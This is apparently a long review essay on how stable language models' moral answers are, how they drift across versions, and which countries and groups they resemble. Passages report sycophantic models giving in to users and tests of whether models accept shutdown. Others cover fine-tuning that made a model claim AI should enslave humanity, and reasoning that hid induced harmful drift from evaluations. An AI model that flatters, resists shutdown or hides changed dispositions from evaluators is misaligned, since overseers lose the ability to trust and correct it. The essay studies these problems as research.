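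Some newer studies come closer to this. *Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) holds the decision constant and changes only what the person in the story did before. In one example, a model plays Alex, who has received €30 by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. Before deciding, the model reads about an unrelated good, neutral or bad thing that Alex once did. The test pairs 120 sets of such histories with 120 decisions, and rotates the labels on the options so that a bias toward one letter isn't mistaken for a moral preference. The models' choices changed systematically with how good or bad the earlier conduct was. This is good evidence that history matters even when it has no bearing on the decision. But the history is a character's, and a model may treat its own earlier answers differently.

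*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) uses a design that can test that difference. A model rates on a scale from 1 to 7 whether a young adult or a parent of three should get a hospital bed first. The prompt attributes a previous answer of 3 to either the model or the user. Since the dilemma is identical in both versions, any gap between the model's new answers must come from who supposedly gave the previous one.

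Models can also behave differently over a series of decisions than in a single one. *TPvG* (2026) tested eleven models on a moral task that measures how much money they keep, presented either as one decision or as a sequence. The models kept an average of £6.03 more in the sequential versions. People also kept more in sequence, but their pattern across the sequential versions differed from the models'. Single questions may therefore overstate how generous a model would be over a longer task.

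### Preferences that run in a circle

Wu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their data, that models have no stable moral principles. They base it partly on transitivity. If a model puts care above fairness and fairness above loyalty, it should also put care above loyalty. If it puts loyalty above care instead, its preferences are non-transitive, and no ranking of the three values can describe them.

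On average, the models' choices among these three values fit a ranking rather than a circle, with loyalty last and care and fairness almost level. They chose care over loyalty 81 per cent of the time, fairness over loyalty 83 per cent, and care over fairness 52 per cent. Wu and colleagues present DeepSeek-V3's choices among care, sanctity and fairness as an example of non-transitivity. The model chose care over sanctity 59 per cent of the time, sanctity over fairness 57 per cent, and care over fairness 52 per cent. These choices also fit a ranking, with care first and fairness last. They fail only a stricter requirement, that the model should choose care over fairness at least as often as it chooses care over sanctity.

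The paper's appendix, which uses Schwartz's ten values, does contain circular preferences. GLM-4-Air chose self-direction over conformity 65 per cent of the time and conformity over stimulation 77 per cent, yet stimulation over self-direction 80 per cent. Round win rates such as 80, 75 and 60 per cent recur for such pairs, which suggests that few dilemmas set these values against each other. The appendix is also inconsistent, because models favour conformity over tradition in the text but tradition over conformity in the table.

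A deeper problem with the method is that each comparison pools different stories. A person may judge a serious injury to be worse than a minor lie in one story, and a serious lie to be worse than a minor injury in another. Even if their principles were perfectly steady, their choices could form a circle, depending on which stories paired which values. A fair test has to use the same items in every comparison.

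Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, do this with five newer models, including GPT-5.2, Grok and Llama 4. They use six sets of wrongs, ranging from a severe set to a mild one. Each set contains seven wrongs, such as physical harm, disloyalty and disrespect for authority, and the model compares them two at a time and chooses the worse one. Each set appears in two presentation orders, which gives 60 tests across the five models. The researchers read the probability of each choice directly from the model instead of sampling answers.

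In 36 of the 60 tests (60 per cent), the model's more likely choice in every pair fit a single ranking. Only eight tests (13 per cent) met a stricter standard, which required the model to follow the ranking with at least 90 per cent probability in every pair. Six of those eight were tests of GPT-5.2. Thirteen tests (22 per cent) met a third standard, which allowed the model to switch between several rankings.

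At sixty per cent, the models are clearly not choosing at random. Seven wrongs make 21 pairs, and choices made by coin toss would fit a single ranking only about once in 400 tests. Some of the order may come from habit, however. A model that favours whichever option comes first can produce a consistent ranking that flips when the presentation is reversed. Something similar happened in one of Grok's sets, where physical harm fell from the worst wrong to the second least bad. Reversing the presentation changed the ranking, or the places where it broke down, in 26 of 30 cases. That count includes cases where only two neighbouring wrongs traded places, but it still means that the rankings are rarely exact.

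When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all sets and both orders, four of the five models produced a clear ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. They call this an artefact because the average ranking matched none of the individual ones, but I think it would be hasty to dismiss the average for that reason.

Averaging over both orders of the options is the usual way to cancel a model's preference for the first one, so the average may show a real tendency that is too weak to settle individual cases. If so, the average describes the model fairly overall but doesn't reliably predict its answer to a particular dilemma.

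### Facts that ought to matter

Some changes to a dilemma are morally relevant, at least to most people. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) added one of three things to 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule: an explicit statement of the good the violation would do, a vivid description of suffering, or a personal tie, so that "hostages" became "your family". They asked 22 models for a choice 60 times per dilemma, varying the wording and the order of options to average out their effects.

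In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models mostly kept to the rule. Each kind of addition made nearly all of them more willing to break it, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Stated benefits had the largest effect on average, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to suffering and personal ties. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than their predecessors, while newer open models such as Llama and DeepSeek shifted more.

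These results make it less likely that models ignore outcomes, and may explain why Yuan and colleagues saw so few switches. If a model's probability of breaking a rule rises from 20 to 30 per cent, its most likely answer stays the same, and a test at temperature zero records no change. But Sauter and Schirmer did not test morally irrelevant additions as a control, and all the additions they used favoured breaking the rule. Part of the shift could therefore be a response to any added text that favours one option.

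They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. Personal ties moved people most, by 12.2 points, and stated benefits least, by 8.3, roughly the opposite of the average model. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift in the same cases. This matters for cultural alignment because obligation to kin is one of the ways countries differ on the Inglehart-Welzel map. A model could match a country's answers to general questions and still give family too little weight once a relative is involved. The survey averaged all respondents together, so it cannot show whose sense of family obligation a model is closest to.

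### When the user disagrees

In a conversation, often the only new element is the user's opinion, and models tend to give in to it, which researchers call sycophancy. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) tests for this in models that judge pictures as well as text, by contradicting their first moral judgement. On one set of questions, every model became less accurate, though the Gemini models and Qwen-VL-Max declined less. On a second set, accuracy often rose.

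Most of the models were right less than half the time on the second set, and a model that is usually wrong on two-option questions will improve by switching, so the rise doesn't show that disagreement helped the models to think. Nor is every change a concession to the user. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small and older model, first answered A to 73 per cent of the second set and B to 27 per cent. If it had given in each time, the shares would have swapped. Instead it answered B every time, so it must have kept to B on questions where the user had just rejected B. The much larger Qwen3-VL-32B went from 59 to 66 per cent for A, but a small net change can hide many switches in both directions.

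### Rigid and unstable at once

The audit by Liu and colleagues mistakenly attributes Wu and colleagues' five-step results to Yuan and colleagues' single dilemmas. It also describes those dilemmas as intensifying "across three sequential tasks", but the dilemmas are separate, and the tasks are three sets of questions about them: which action a model prefers, whether outcomes change its choice, and whether it follows a stated preference.

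The audit then reports that care held steady across the steps while agreement on authority declined, and that GLM-4-Air was stable while DeepSeek was volatile. These patterns appear in Wu and colleagues' data, where a "stable" model is one that kept its rank among the nine models. Yuan and colleagues did not score care or authority, and they tested no GLM or DeepSeek model.

Liu and colleagues also describe models as both rigid and fundamentally unstable. The two descriptions are compatible because they apply to different dilemmas. The 93 per cent preference for truth covers only dilemmas that a model answered the same way in every wording. The evidence of instability comes from the rest, which for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about one dilemma in six.

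How easily a model's moral verdict shifts depends on what changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the verdicts of four models held up fairly well against superficial changes to the text but often changed with the narrator's point of view, and most often with the way the researchers asked for a verdict. Claims of general stability also need careful reading. *The Moral Consistency Pipeline* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2025) reports stable moral behaviour in GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek, but it scores wording, toxicity and how closely an answer resembles the question, so a model could reverse its verdict without lowering its score.

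"Fundamentally unstable" is therefore too strong, and so is the audit's cultural interpretation of the rigidity. Liu and colleagues take the models' preference for community over the individual as a sign of "deeply embedded collectivist orientations". But two American models generated those dilemmas, and Yuan and colleagues did not test them on people in any country, so it is unknown whether 72 per cent is more collectivist than the answers people in Wuhan or Ohio would give.

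## Do a model's moral answers change over months and years, and should they?

If a model answers a moral question differently in March and June, either the difference is due to chance or the developer changed something, such as the model, its hidden instructions or how much it reasons before answering. Outsiders often can't tell which, because companies sometimes change a product without changing its name. A study of a model's values therefore describes the model as it was when tested, and the study's usefulness depends on how long the results hold.

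### The same questions, weeks apart

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put twenty moral dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In each dilemma, someone can break a moral rule for a greater good. Huang scored each model's stance from −1 (keep the rule) to +1 (serve the greater good), and later sent three of the models thousands of the same prompts again, with reasoning switched off.

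| Model | Time between the two rounds | Answers compared | Same answer both times | Change in average stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | four weeks | 2,981 | 97.5% | −0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | two weeks | 5,440 | 98.8% | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 to 14 days | 5,251 | 85.6% | +0.001 |

Luna's answer changed about one time in seven, but probably not because of the passage of time. Agreement was 86 per cent after about fourteen days and 83 per cent after about three, although only 126 answers had the shorter gap. Steady drift would have made agreement lower after the longer gap. Chance alone can explain the changes, because Huang used a temperature of 1, which leaves the usual randomness in place. A model that gives one of two answers with probability *p* gives the same answer twice with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². At *p* = 0.92 this is 0.85, so an unchanged model that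 favoured one answer 92 per cent of the time on every question would match Luna's rate of agreement.

Huang did find a change in Claude Sonnet 4.6, though perhaps not a moral one. Many models answer "no" both when asked whether they approve of an action and when asked whether they oppose it. Huang separates this yes-no bias into components, including tendencies to choose a particular word and to choose whichever option comes first or last. In Sonnet 4.6, one component roughly halved within seven weeks although the model's name stayed the same, and Huang did not identify the cause. Someone who asked only "do you approve?" before and after could have mistaken this for a change of moral view.

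Changing how much a model reasons can shift its moral answers far more than the passing of a few weeks. On one dilemma about medicine, GPT-5.4 mini's stance was −0.28 without reasoning, +0.13 with a little and +0.66 with a lot, but Claude Opus 5 shifted by only about 0.06 under maximum reasoning. A company can therefore change some models' moral answers by changing the default amount of reasoning, without releasing a new version.

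### New releases and unchanged names

An early study of drift, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. These models are long out of date, but the study included a check that later work often lacks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that the researchers also asked the same version twice and found that its answers differed 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time. A difference between versions counts as drift only if it exceeds this level.

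Kaplan also describes two newer studies. Naser (2026) traced changes in moral values across the released versions of 14 models. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name in the API, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Kaplan objects that neither study reports the smallest change its method could detect. A reversal is a large effect, but two test dates can't show whether it is part of a trend, and harmful behaviour is different from cultural values.

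*The Moving Target* compares three successive generations of each of the Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models, using five tests of trustworthiness and 36,000 answers. Scores changed from one generation to the next by much more than chance would produce. The tests do not measure moral values, so the results support only the general point that one generation's score is a poor guide to the next generation's.

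It would be worse if upgrades moved models steadily away from the public's moral views. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared models from most major companies with a nationally representative sample of people and found larger differences for more capable models. Since companies usually replace a model with a more capable one, each upgrade might widen the gap. But the study compares different models rather than following one product over time, so this is a guess. Post-training is one stage where such shifts could arise, and *Value Drifts* (Bhatia et al., 2025) traces how models acquire values during it.

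Researchers can limit the problem by recording exactly which version of a model they tested. A dated name such as "gpt-4-0613" refers to a particular release, while a general name may point to whichever version is current. Anyone can keep a copy of an openly available model and rerun it later, which is impossible with a commercial model once its owner withdraws it.

### How to tell drift from noise

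Kaplan adapts the procedure laboratories use to check a scale. They weigh the same object twice, then weigh a known standard, and state the smallest difference the scale can detect. Kaplan tests traits such as whether a model declines resources it doesn't need and accepts being shut down, but the procedure would work equally well for a values questionnaire.

A null test is like weighing the same object twice. The researcher takes two independent samples of answers from an unchanged model, so any difference between them is noise. Kaplan did this for 40 set-ups on the self-interest questions. The two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points, in either direction, and only two of the 40 differences were statistically significant, as expected from chance.

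For the known standard, Kaplan altered models by a controlled amount. He trained each one further on 6,000 medical questions and answers, with a chosen share of the answers, the "dose", being subtly harmful. Everything else about the training stayed the same. Drift is the difference in the share of acceptable answers between the altered model and one trained only on correct advice. Comparing with that model, rather than the original, separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of further training.

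The smallest drift that a test would detect 80 per cent of the time is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the usual 5 per cent significance level plus 0.84 for the 80 per cent detection rate). With 30 self-interest questions, each in six wordings, this minimum was about 3 points for a model whose answers hardly varied and 8 to 11 points for a more variable one. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the minimum takes four times as many questions. Adding wordings of the same question helps less than adding new questions, because answers to different wordings are correlated.

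A finding of "no change" should include the largest change the test could have missed. Suppose a model favours obedience in 62 per cent of its answers in March and 58 per cent in June, and the standard error of the difference is 3 points. The drop of 4 points isn't significant. But the 90 per cent confidence interval, which Kaplan uses for this purpose, runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 1, so the test can't rule out a fall of up to 9 points.

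A single overall score can also miss drift that affects only a few traits. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, Kaplan found clear shifts in two while the overall score stayed the same. Similarly, a model's average distance from a country across Schwartz's ten values could stay the same if the model moved closer on some values and further away on others.

### Drift that reasoning hides

Kaplan's main result concerns Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can answer with or without reasoning first. The table compares the same trained models in both modes.

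| Harmful share of training | Self-interest drift, reasoning on (points) | Self-interest drift, reasoning off (points) | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

A model trained on three-quarters harmful advice looked the same as one trained on correct advice when reasoning was on, but its share of acceptable answers was 30 percentage points lower when reasoning was off. Measurements of the model's internal state also shifted steadily with the amount of harmful advice, so the training had changed the model, but a few hundred tokens (words or word fragments) of reasoning were enough to keep most of the change out of its answers. Meaningless filler text hid roughly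 half as much of the change as real reasoning did, though Kaplan is less certain of this estimate.

The evidence comes from two small models, and only one of them showed the hiding effect, since the other, Llama 3.1 8B, has no reasoning phase. Kaplan also induced the drift deliberately, using far more concentrated harmful material than an ordinary update is likely to contain. Nobody has shown that reasoning would hide a shift in values such as how much weight a model gives to family duty. The precaution takes little effort, however, because a researcher only has to run the same questions with and without reasoning.

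### People change their answers too

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, though studies of alignment usually treat human answers as a fixed target. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 choices, and six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise.

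The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average they departed from their own usual choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the considerations conflicted. For a rough comparison with Huang's figures, someone who departs from their usual choice 10 per cent of the time will give two different answers to a repeated question in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of cases. If everyone were equally unsteady, 6 to 20 per cent would become 11 to 32 per cent. The two Claude models gave different answers in 1 to 3 per cent of cases and Luna in 14 per cent. The dilemmas were different, so this doesn't prove that models are steadier than people, but people clearly aren't perfectly consistent.

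Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should follow some of these changes and ignore others. If a participant's view develops through reflection, the later answer is a better guide to what the person values. If the participant is tired, neither answer deserves special weight. But researchers can't tell from the choices alone why a participant's answers changed. Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. A person who stops considering a patient's past drinking may have decided that it is unfair to count it, or may want to finish sooner.

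Unstable answers are a problem for preference data, which usually record a choice once. Keswani and colleagues trained simple programs to predict participants' choices, and error rates were 5 to 16 per cent higher for the people whose answers were least stable than for those whose answers were most stable. Errors for the least stable group also increased over time. Repeating some questions would show how much of the data is noise, and asking for reasons would help identify real changes of mind.

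### Which period's opinions do models match?

The values of whole populations also change, so a model could in principle score lower because it is more up to date than the World Values Survey answers researchers compare it with.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested which of the survey's last three completed waves models match best. They used the 75 opinion questions common to the waves of 2005–2009, 2010–2014 and 2017–2022, and had each model state a percentage for every answer option. Their score is

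alignment = 1 − (Wasserstein distance ÷ (number of options − 1)), averaged over the questions.

The Wasserstein distance measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. If a tenth of the answers must move one step, from "agree" to "strongly agree", the distance is 0.1, and if they must move two steps, it is 0.2. Unlike the Jensen-Shannon divergence, it counts a difference between neighboring answers as smaller than a difference between answers far apart on the scale.

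GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both matched the most recent wave best. Liu, Kaneko and Chu suggest this is because the people who rate answers during training hold present-day views and because the mobile internet has produced more text about recent opinions, but they did not test either explanation.

The finding also covers only some countries. For this comparison, the researchers kept countries whose answers a model matched about as well as the average of all human answers did, within a margin of 0.02. They report that DeepSeek-R1 matches most countries worse than that average does, with Egypt, Libya and Myanmar among the clearest cases. The result therefore can't show whether the model is closer to Egyptians of recent years or to those of 2008, even though outdated or second-hand material seems most likely to matter for countries like Egypt.

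The best match among three past periods may still lag behind current opinion. Once the survey's eighth wave is complete, researchers can check whether models fit it better than they fit the seventh. Until then, a small gap between a model and the seventh wave could be an error in the model or a real change in the population's views.

### Constancy or a frozen set of values?

There are good reasons to want a model's moral answers to stay the same. Two people who ask about the same situation in March and in June can fairly expect the same advice, and a safety test is of little use if its results no longer apply within weeks. Changes between versions also rarely result from moral reflection. Kaplan cites work by Betley and colleagues in which training a model to write insecure computer code led it to assert, in response to unrelated questions, that AI should enslave humanity. If a side effect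 of technical work can change moral answers that much, an answer doesn't deserve more trust just because it is newer.

The objection is that an unchanging model's answers gradually stop matching the moral views of the people who use it. A model fitted to public opinion in the 1950s would still give that decade's views on divorce and homosexuality.

Developers could instead refit their models to each new survey. This would keep the models current, but they would adopt every change in opinion, whatever its cause. Opinion can shift because people have heard better arguments, but also because of war, censorship or a campaign against a minority. The distinction that Keswani and colleagues draw for individuals is even harder to apply to a country, since each survey wave uses a new sample and researchers can't follow one person's reasoning. Developers might also try to project moral trends forward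 and train models to give the answers they expect people to give in the future. But trends can reverse, and the models would then be acting on values that few living people had endorsed.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether moral opinion tends to improve as it changes. People who think it does will see a model with fixed moral answers as an obstacle, while those who fear it will get worse may welcome such a model as a safeguard. Survey data cannot settle this because they record people's opinions without showing whether those opinions are right.

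A developer can reduce the conflict between giving consistent answers and keeping up with changing values by holding a model's answers constant within a release and changing them only in announced updates. For each update, the developer would state the reason and run a null test to show that no other answers changed. Users would get predictable advice without being tied permanently to one period's values. The developer would still have to decide which changes in opinion to adopt, but that decision would at least be visible.

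### When models change the people they are compared with

An experiment published in April 2026 gives reason to doubt that human values develop independently of the models, as all of these options assume. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, instructed GPT-4o to argue from either deontological principles (follow moral rules) or utilitarian ones (seek the best overall outcome). In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions, typically in two or three exchanges, and judged it again. Two weeks later they judged the dilemmas alone again.

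In half of the dilemmas, the benefit of a harmful act outweighed the harm, and in the other half it did not. A person who rejects the act in both kinds of dilemma is following a rule, while a person who rejects it only when the benefit is too small is weighing outcomes. Comparing each participant's answers across the two kinds gives separate scores for deontological and utilitarian inclination.

Each version strengthened the inclination it argued for. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the first gap had shrunk by about two-fifths, to 0.53, and the second by a quarter, to 0.73, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight. Participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some of the lasting effect could come from remembering particular conclusions.

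The second study makes memory less likely to be the whole explanation. Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned 274 Americans to one of the two versions or to a control group that worked alone, then asked about 11 proposed policies that the discussions had not covered. The deontological version strengthened people's rule-based inclination, which was associated with a lower intention to vote for all 11 policies, including both gun restrictions and the death penalty. Lyu and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to endorse any change that might break a moral rule. The utilitarian version had no detectable effect of this kind on policy views. Random assignment shows that the discussions changed people's moral inclinations, but not that those inclinations caused the policy views, since other characteristics could influence both.

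Ordinary models don't usually argue for one ethical theory through 20 dilemmas in a row, so their influence is probably weaker per conversation, but they talk with far more people over much longer periods. If they have any lasting influence, alignment scores become harder to interpret. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's answers are in favour of a practice and 40 per cent of the population approves of it. If conversations with the model raise public approval to 45 per cent, the gap falls from 20 points to 15, and the model appears better aligned even though only public opinion has changed.

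A frozen model also matters more if it influences public opinion. Suppose support for a view would rise by 1 point a year by itself, but conversations with a model pull the public back towards the model's position by a tenth of the gap each year. If the model stays at the starting level, the gap grows until it reaches 10 points. The pull is then 1 point a year, which cancels the rise, and opinion stops moving. If developers keep updating the model but it lags five years behind the public, support ends up rising at a steady rate *v*, where *v* = 1 − 0.1 × 5*v*. This gives about 0.67 points a year, so the lag slows the change by a third. The size of the pull is invented, and the effects of several models with different values might partly cancel out.

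Measuring how much models influence people's values would require following people with different levels of access to a model over years, ideally with access assigned at random. Survey waves alone aren't enough, because much else has changed at the same time. But the seventh wave, unlike later ones, records what people valued before conversations with language models became common, because its fieldwork ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

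## Which countries and social groups do models' answers resemble?

If conversations with a model pull people towards its views, it matters which countries and social groups already hold those views.

### The first comparisons

An early comparison, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), covered only the United States. The researchers put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They used the Wasserstein distance to compare the probabilities each model gave to the options with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The mismatch between the models and these groups was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Base models came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while models trained on human feedback came closest to liberal,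 educated and wealthy people. One of the newer models expressed approval of President Biden more than 99 per cent of the time, far more uniformly than any large group of Americans.

Durmus and colleagues extended the comparison to other countries later that year, in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They gave a model from Anthropic 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international polls, and used the Jensen-Shannon measure to score how similar its answers were to those of people in each country. By default, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the prompt named a country, the answers became more similar to that country's, though they sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably make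 the answers more similar to those of its speakers.

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map with 107 countries and territories. All five landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the three newest models which country to speak for brought their answers closer to that country's values for 71 to 81 per cent of countries.

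These studies used different questions and measures but found a similar lean. But they tested mostly American models that companies have since replaced. The two international studies also treated each country as a unit, even though the American study had already shown that a model can resemble one part of a country's population much more than another.

### Europeans by country, income and religion

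The most detailed recent evidence comes from *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, published in August 2026 by Wightman, Bied and De Bie of Ghent University. They used the 2023–24 European Social Survey, which had 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They tested ten model set-ups from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. Each set-up answered every question 20 times in English, and they used its most frequent answer. The questions covered Schwartz's values, trust, climate change, gender equality and gay rights.

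For one person, one model and one question, the score is

alignment = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ number of options),

and a person's overall score is the average over the questions. If a person picks option 2 of five and the model picks option 4, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Opposite ends of the scale still score 0.2, because the largest possible distance is four steps.

The formula favours models that avoid taking a position. A model that always picks the middle of a five-point scale is never more than two steps from anyone's answer, so it can't score below 0.6. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the two highest overall scores, 0.745 and 0.708, and both tend to answer near the midpoint. GPT-5.5 scored 0.581. When the researchers resampled the models' answers, the overall scores shifted noticeably but the gaps between groups of people hardly changed, so the gaps are the more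 useful result. The table shows the gaps averaged over all ten set-ups, and the last column converts them to steps on a five-option question.

| Better-matched group | Worse-matched group | Gap in score | Steps on a five-option question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.090 | 0.45 |
| Protestants | Muslims and Eastern Orthodox | 0.051 | 0.26 |
| People most comfortable with their household income | People least comfortable with it | 0.039 | 0.19 |
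| Women | Men | 0.010 | 0.05 |

Even the largest gap is under half a step per question. But a small average gap can include large gaps on particular questions, and the direction was consistent. Scores rose with education, with a further jump between a master's degree and a doctorate, and people in white-collar jobs matched the models better than people in manual jobs. Unemployed people and people with little interest in politics scored lower. Scandinavian and central European countries generally scored highest, and some Balkan and Baltic countries scored lowest.

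Models' answers matched those of people living on farms or in the countryside better than those of people in big cities. The match was also better than average for people who spent the least time online and for those who spent the most. The results for rural people and the least-online group don't fit the picture of models whose answers resemble those of a connected urban elite. If models simply repeated the opinions of people who write on the web, their answers should have matched the least-online group poorly.

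The religious gap may depend heavily on the choice of questions. Several were about gay rights or equality between men and women, and most models either refused to answer these or answered in favour of equal rights. Wightman and colleagues suggest that traditional views on these topics may explain why religious people, and perhaps men, scored lower. A questionnaire with more questions about helping neighbours or caring for parents might show a smaller gap or none.

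Differences in wealth, education and religion explain little of the gap between countries. Reweighting the respondents so that every country had roughly the same social mix barely changed the spread between country averages. The standard deviation fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.0231 to 0.0228 for DeepSeek V4. A Bulgarian with the same education, income and religion as a Swede would therefore still tend to give answers further from the models'.

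Country alone explained between 15 and 22 per cent of the variation in people's scores for most models, though the figure was as low as 7.3 per cent for Mistral Large and as high as 27.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Country explained at least about as much as all 15 social characteristics together. Combining country with those characteristics explained between 27.8 per cent (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8 per cent (Claude Opus 4.7), which left more than half of the variation unexplained for every model.

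How much country mattered also depended on what counted as a value. On the 21 questions based on Schwartz's theory, which ask about things like loyalty to friends, country explained much less for the OpenAI and DeepSeek models and for Mistral Medium. Opinions on adoption by gay couples or European unification depend more on a country's politics and media than a general commitment to loyalty does. A study with more policy questions can therefore make nationality look more important.

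### Models made in China

A model's country of origin was a poor guide to its answers. In the European data, the same social groups tended to score above or below average whichever company had made the model. The DeepSeek models' answers also resembled those of the OpenAI models, while the three Claude models were not particularly similar to one another. This fits with *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, which reported an American lean in Chinese models.

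This doesn't show that DeepSeek's models answer less like Chinese people than like Europeans, since the survey had no Chinese sample and the prompts were in English. But Liu, Kaneko and Chu reported that DeepSeek-R1 fit countries such as Egypt poorly, which suggests that a model from a non-Western developer won't necessarily fit non-Western countries well.

In *DiverValue-Bench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) seem to report much larger gaps between countries. They tested five models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao-1.5-Pro from the Chinese company ByteDance, on 23,763 items built from the feedback of 1,396 users born in 74 countries or regions. Each model saw a user's profile and a question, and three language models judged whether its answer suited that user's preferences. The five models' success rates ranged from 82.9 to 94.9 per cent for users born in Portugal and from 72.5 to 98.0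 per cent for those born in Indonesia, but from 5.6 to 27.8 per cent for Brazil, 0 to 5.6 per cent for Honduras and 0 to 44.4 per cent for Kenya.

These gaps probably do not reflect differences between nations. The three lowest scores, 5.6, 27.8 and 44.4 per cent, match one, five and eight successes in 18 attempts, and the benchmark has an average of 17 items per user. Each of these three countries may therefore be represented by a single person. Liang and colleagues warn that some countries have few users and that the results do not represent national populations.

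The "values" in this benchmark are also preferences about answers, such as whether they should be factual, fluent or creative. Two Kenyans may differ on these preferences but agree completely about divorce. The overall ranking, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 79.3 per cent to DeepSeek-V3 at 62.6 per cent, mainly shows how well the models follow a user's stated wishes. Three of the five tested models (GPT-4o, Doubao and DeepSeek) also served as the judges.

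### Why speaking a language isn't enough

Users rarely tell a model where they are from, but their language can be a clue. A model could infer from a question in Danish that the user is probably Danish and answer accordingly. If it had learned Danish mainly from texts by Danes, it might answer that way without making this inference.

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether it does in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They used three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three generations of OpenAI models, up to GPT-4o. They asked each model to imagine surveying people on a topic and to write down their replies, rather than to give its own opinion. Another model labelled each reply as for or against. This let them correlate the share in favour on each topic with the share in the World Values Survey and its European sister survey.

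Models that did better on language tests did not always match the language's speakers better, so fluency doesn't automatically bring cultural knowledge. In the Gemma family, higher test scores went with a closer match in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, the relationship was positive only in English, indistinguishable from zero in Danish and Portuguese, and negative in Dutch. With only three models per family, these results can't establish a general relationship in either direction.

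The researchers also compared the answers with American and local opinion. Five of the six models were closer to American opinion in Dutch, three in Danish, and none in Portuguese. Danish and Dutch are useful test cases because each is spoken mainly in one country, and the results do not cleanly fit either of two explanations. A model that simply absorbed the opinions in Danish and Dutch text should have been closer to local opinion in both languages, while a model whose opinions came only from English-language post-training should have been closer to American opinion in both.

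No model matched any population well. The best correlations were around 0.4, whereas most of the countries studied correlate with one another at 0.7 to 0.95. Part of the shortfall is noise, since the models' replies to the same topics varied a lot and an inconsistent model cannot correlate strongly with anything. Rystrøm and colleagues found that consistency predicted a good match better than language skill did.

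*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025), the study with the widest range of languages, found little sign that models match a language's speakers less well when there is less text in that language. It builds on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Of the roughly 40 million answers collected, the researchers used those from the 130 countries with at least 100 participants. They wrote 460 dilemmas, translated them into 107 languages and presented each in both orders, which gives 98,440 questions.

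Jin and colleagues summarized each model's choices in each language as six percentages, such as how often it spared the young over the old, women over men, or the larger group over the smaller one. They compared these with the choices of people in countries where the language is spoken. Most of the 19 models, all from 2024 or earlier, matched people poorly. The match varied considerably between languages, but was about as good in minor languages as in major ones.

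This is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it sounds, because a model can be equally bad in every language. The dilemmas were also written in English and translated with Google Translate, so a model might give the same answer in Swahili as in English because the question is still an English speaker's. Even so, the result counts against the idea that more text in a language is enough to bring a model closer to its speakers' moral choices.

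### How one model redraws the moral map

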